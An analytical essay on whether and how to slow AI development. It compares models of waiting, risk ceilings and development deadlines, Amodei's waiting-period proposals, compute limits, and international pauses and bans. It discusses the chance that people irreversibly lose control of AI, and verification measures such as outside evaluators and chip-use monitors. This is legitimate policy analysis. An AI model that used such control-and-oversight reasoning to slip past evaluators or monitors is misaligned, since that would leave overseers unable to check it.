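Waiting is worthwhile while safety work removes danger faster than the wait adds it. Binder's model of this choice has a single aim, which is that humanity survives to have a safe superintelligence. Say that q is the risk that launching superintelligence would be fatal, and that safety work reduces q at a yearly rate r. Other dangers, such as engineered diseases, threaten extinction at a yearly rate b. People should then wait until q has fallen to

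b ÷ (r + b)

If q starts at 50%, r is 10% and b is 0.1%, people should wait about 39 years and launch when the risk is 1%. If b is 1%, they should wait 17 years and launch when the risk is 9%. The model leaves out deaths from ordinary causes during the wait. Bostrom includes these deaths, which is largely why he recommends a much shorter pause just before deployment.

Developers can also slow down without stopping. This increases the total state hazard, because people are exposed to each model for longer, but leaves step hazard unchanged, because developers still make all the same advances. A full pause prevents new step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard of existing models continues.

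Suppose AI passes through ten levels of capability. Each move to a new level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each month spent at a level carries a 0.5% risk. If developers spend three months at each level, the total risk is 22%. If they spend six months at each level and learn nothing about safety, it rises to 33%. If the slower pace lets them halve both risks throughout, it falls to 18%. In this example, slowing down lowers the total risk only if it cuts both risks by more than about three eighths.

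Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use this distinction to argue for faster progress. When danger comes from the time people spend at each level of technology, faster progress shortens that time. They also argue that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so growth makes people willing to do so sooner.

The first argument for hurrying works only if the dangerous period ends. In the ten-level example, the monthly risk stops after the last level, perhaps because a safe superintelligence protects everyone. If the system at the last level is hard to control, people who hurry there will spend longer living with it. Speed can also make each step more dangerous, for example if engineers have a week to test a new model instead of three months. The argument about wealth depends on someone spending the money on safety, and companies in a close race may not.

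Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause serious harm, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, and faster as experience makes harm seem less likely. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, the best policy is to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm.

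This is good advice for a hospital or a bank deciding how far to rely on AI, since it could try a system in one department and keep trained staff in case the system failed. The advice helps less against a danger that arises inside an AI company, because even if hospitals refused a new model entirely, its developer could still use it to build the next one.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

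A government could slow AI development by capping the risk from each company. In the AI Futures Project's version, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The government would then require the company to keep that chance below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The risk allowed under that ceiling adds up quickly. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99^12) of causing a catastrophe within a year. With three such companies, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30% within a year and 40% within 17 months. To keep their combined risk to 2% a year, each would need a monthly ceiling of about 1 in 1,800.

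The group itself calls its ceiling of 1% a month enormously high. It chose the figure by estimating how much the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of China. The ceiling therefore reflects what the group thinks is achievable, which may be much more risk than people should accept.

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the danger per month is

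(h + kv) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and v is how fast capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger.

The main scenario starts at the Automated Coder milestone and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Each of three companies may add at most about 1.6% to that risk a month, or 4.9% a month in total. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

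Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. In the main scenario, a company that used all its computing power for safety research could halve the hazard every 2.9 months and finish in about 17 months, within the 30-month deadline. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

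A company can keep the benefits of step-by-step progress by doing the safety research first. For a year, it pauses capability work and puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development schedule using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The table compares two versions of this policy with developing at full speed.

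| Policy | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power on safety | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The two policies with an 8% risk are based on different assumptions about how productive safety research is. The more expensive policy reaches 8% even if research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario, and would reach 2% if research were fully as productive. The cheaper policy reaches 8% only at full productivity. A government that knew more about how well safety research works could therefore achieve the same risk at a much lower cost.

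The more expensive policy would also be harder than it sounds from the 13% figure. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because services would be so much more valuable afterwards. A company without customers for that long would need investors or a government to keep it going.

All these results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from an example the group made up to illustrate its proposal, and the one-year deadline comes from its estimate of how long China would need to catch up. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that a ceiling could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that other forecasts are far lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If the risk at full speed were 5%, a slowdown could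 remove at most 5 percentage points, and customers would still lose a great deal.

A monthly ceiling on risk also limits cumulative risk only loosely. If companies stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The two safer policies do much better because their monthly risk is far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cares about cumulative risk should therefore limit it directly, as well as limiting the risk in any one month.

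Gan's scenario only weakly supports Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the main version, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the beginning, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons stop applying to later models. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after nine months, which results in a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the beginning.

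### How much time pacing would buy

Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, but not halting them, so that safety work can keep up. In September, Amodei proposed doing this in three steps. First, every leading company would let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said parts of the second step would need government support because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.

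In November, Amodei outlined a law that would add risk assessments, mandatory testing and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. The government could also block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

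Anthropic has started with its own 14-day waiting period, as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

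Lifland estimates how long each measure would hold back AI, using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay and could look for better methods to use when training began.

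These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's measures fall well short of his aim. He hopes to gain a year or two, and a 90-day waiting period would gain less than half a year. But a regulator could lengthen the waiting period, and his plan includes other limits, so the plan might still gain a year.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training one set of models and been about to refine them anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Outside evaluators could check whether a delay is real, which is a good reason to have them in place before anyone relies on a company's promise to slow down.

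Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors, at least, didn't seem to mind. One morning's trading doesn't show that a long slowdown would be cheap, and investors may have expected such a short one to cost Anthropic little.

The AI Futures Project proposed stronger measures in August. A government could require companies to use 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, because officials can't reliably tell it apart from capability research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then give its discoveries to its rivals. Another option would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research.

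Limits on computing power and a long lag on research models could both backfire. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, the limits would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points and the lag would raise it by about 17, because people would spend more months exposed to dangerous systems. Fixed limits on computing power also delay progress mostly at lower levels of capability, although the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable later. In August the project considered a well-run risk ceiling the ideal solution, but by December Lifland preferred to limit computing power for now. Assessors can check how a company uses its chips more easily than they can agree on the chance that it will destroy civilisation.

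### Pauses, bans and international agreement

How much a country can slow down alone depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. A slowdown could lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

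A year might be enough for Amodei, whom Mowshowitz describes as relying on good operations and moderate caution. Lifland wants to pause AI research first and then negotiate. He doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. He also thinks an early pause would show China that the United States is serious about an agreement, which could buy years or even decades.

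An international pause would be harder to verify than a domestic one. An American auditor can work inside an American company, but neither the United States nor China would rely on the other's auditors, and either could hide a data centre. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop, in advance, devices that monitor how chips are used. Without such preparation, it says, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

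An agreement could also leave the world in more danger if it collapsed. Countries that went on making chips would have a large stock of unused computing power, and could then advance very quickly. But in Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything during it, because companies resume with more computing power and pass through the dangerous levels faster. This calculation assumes that rushing through a step is no riskier than taking it slowly, which people who fear a collapse would reject.

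Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban development towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Lifland mentions a draft treaty of this kind as one agreement worth seeking. The treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, which its supporters accept because they consider a race more dangerous. There is also some public pressure for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI.

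A long ban would have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Even if companies used all their chips to serve customers, researchers could keep finding ways to build the same system with less computing power. With enough of this progress, a group with a small, hidden data centre might be able to do what only the largest companies can do today. Governments would find this research much harder to monitor than chips. Yudkowsky and Soares's exception for narrow medical AI would also need a workable boundary, because a company could describe a general system as a medical one.

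Other people oppose any slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms for AI companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could still slow down voluntarily, so opposing regulation isn't quite the same as opposing caution. But opponents of any slowdown can argue that rivals might take the lead and that patients would die waiting for a cure.

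About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would, on average, save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay. So someone who opposes even a one-year delay because of those deaths must think that the risk is already very small, or that a year of safety work would hardly reduce it.
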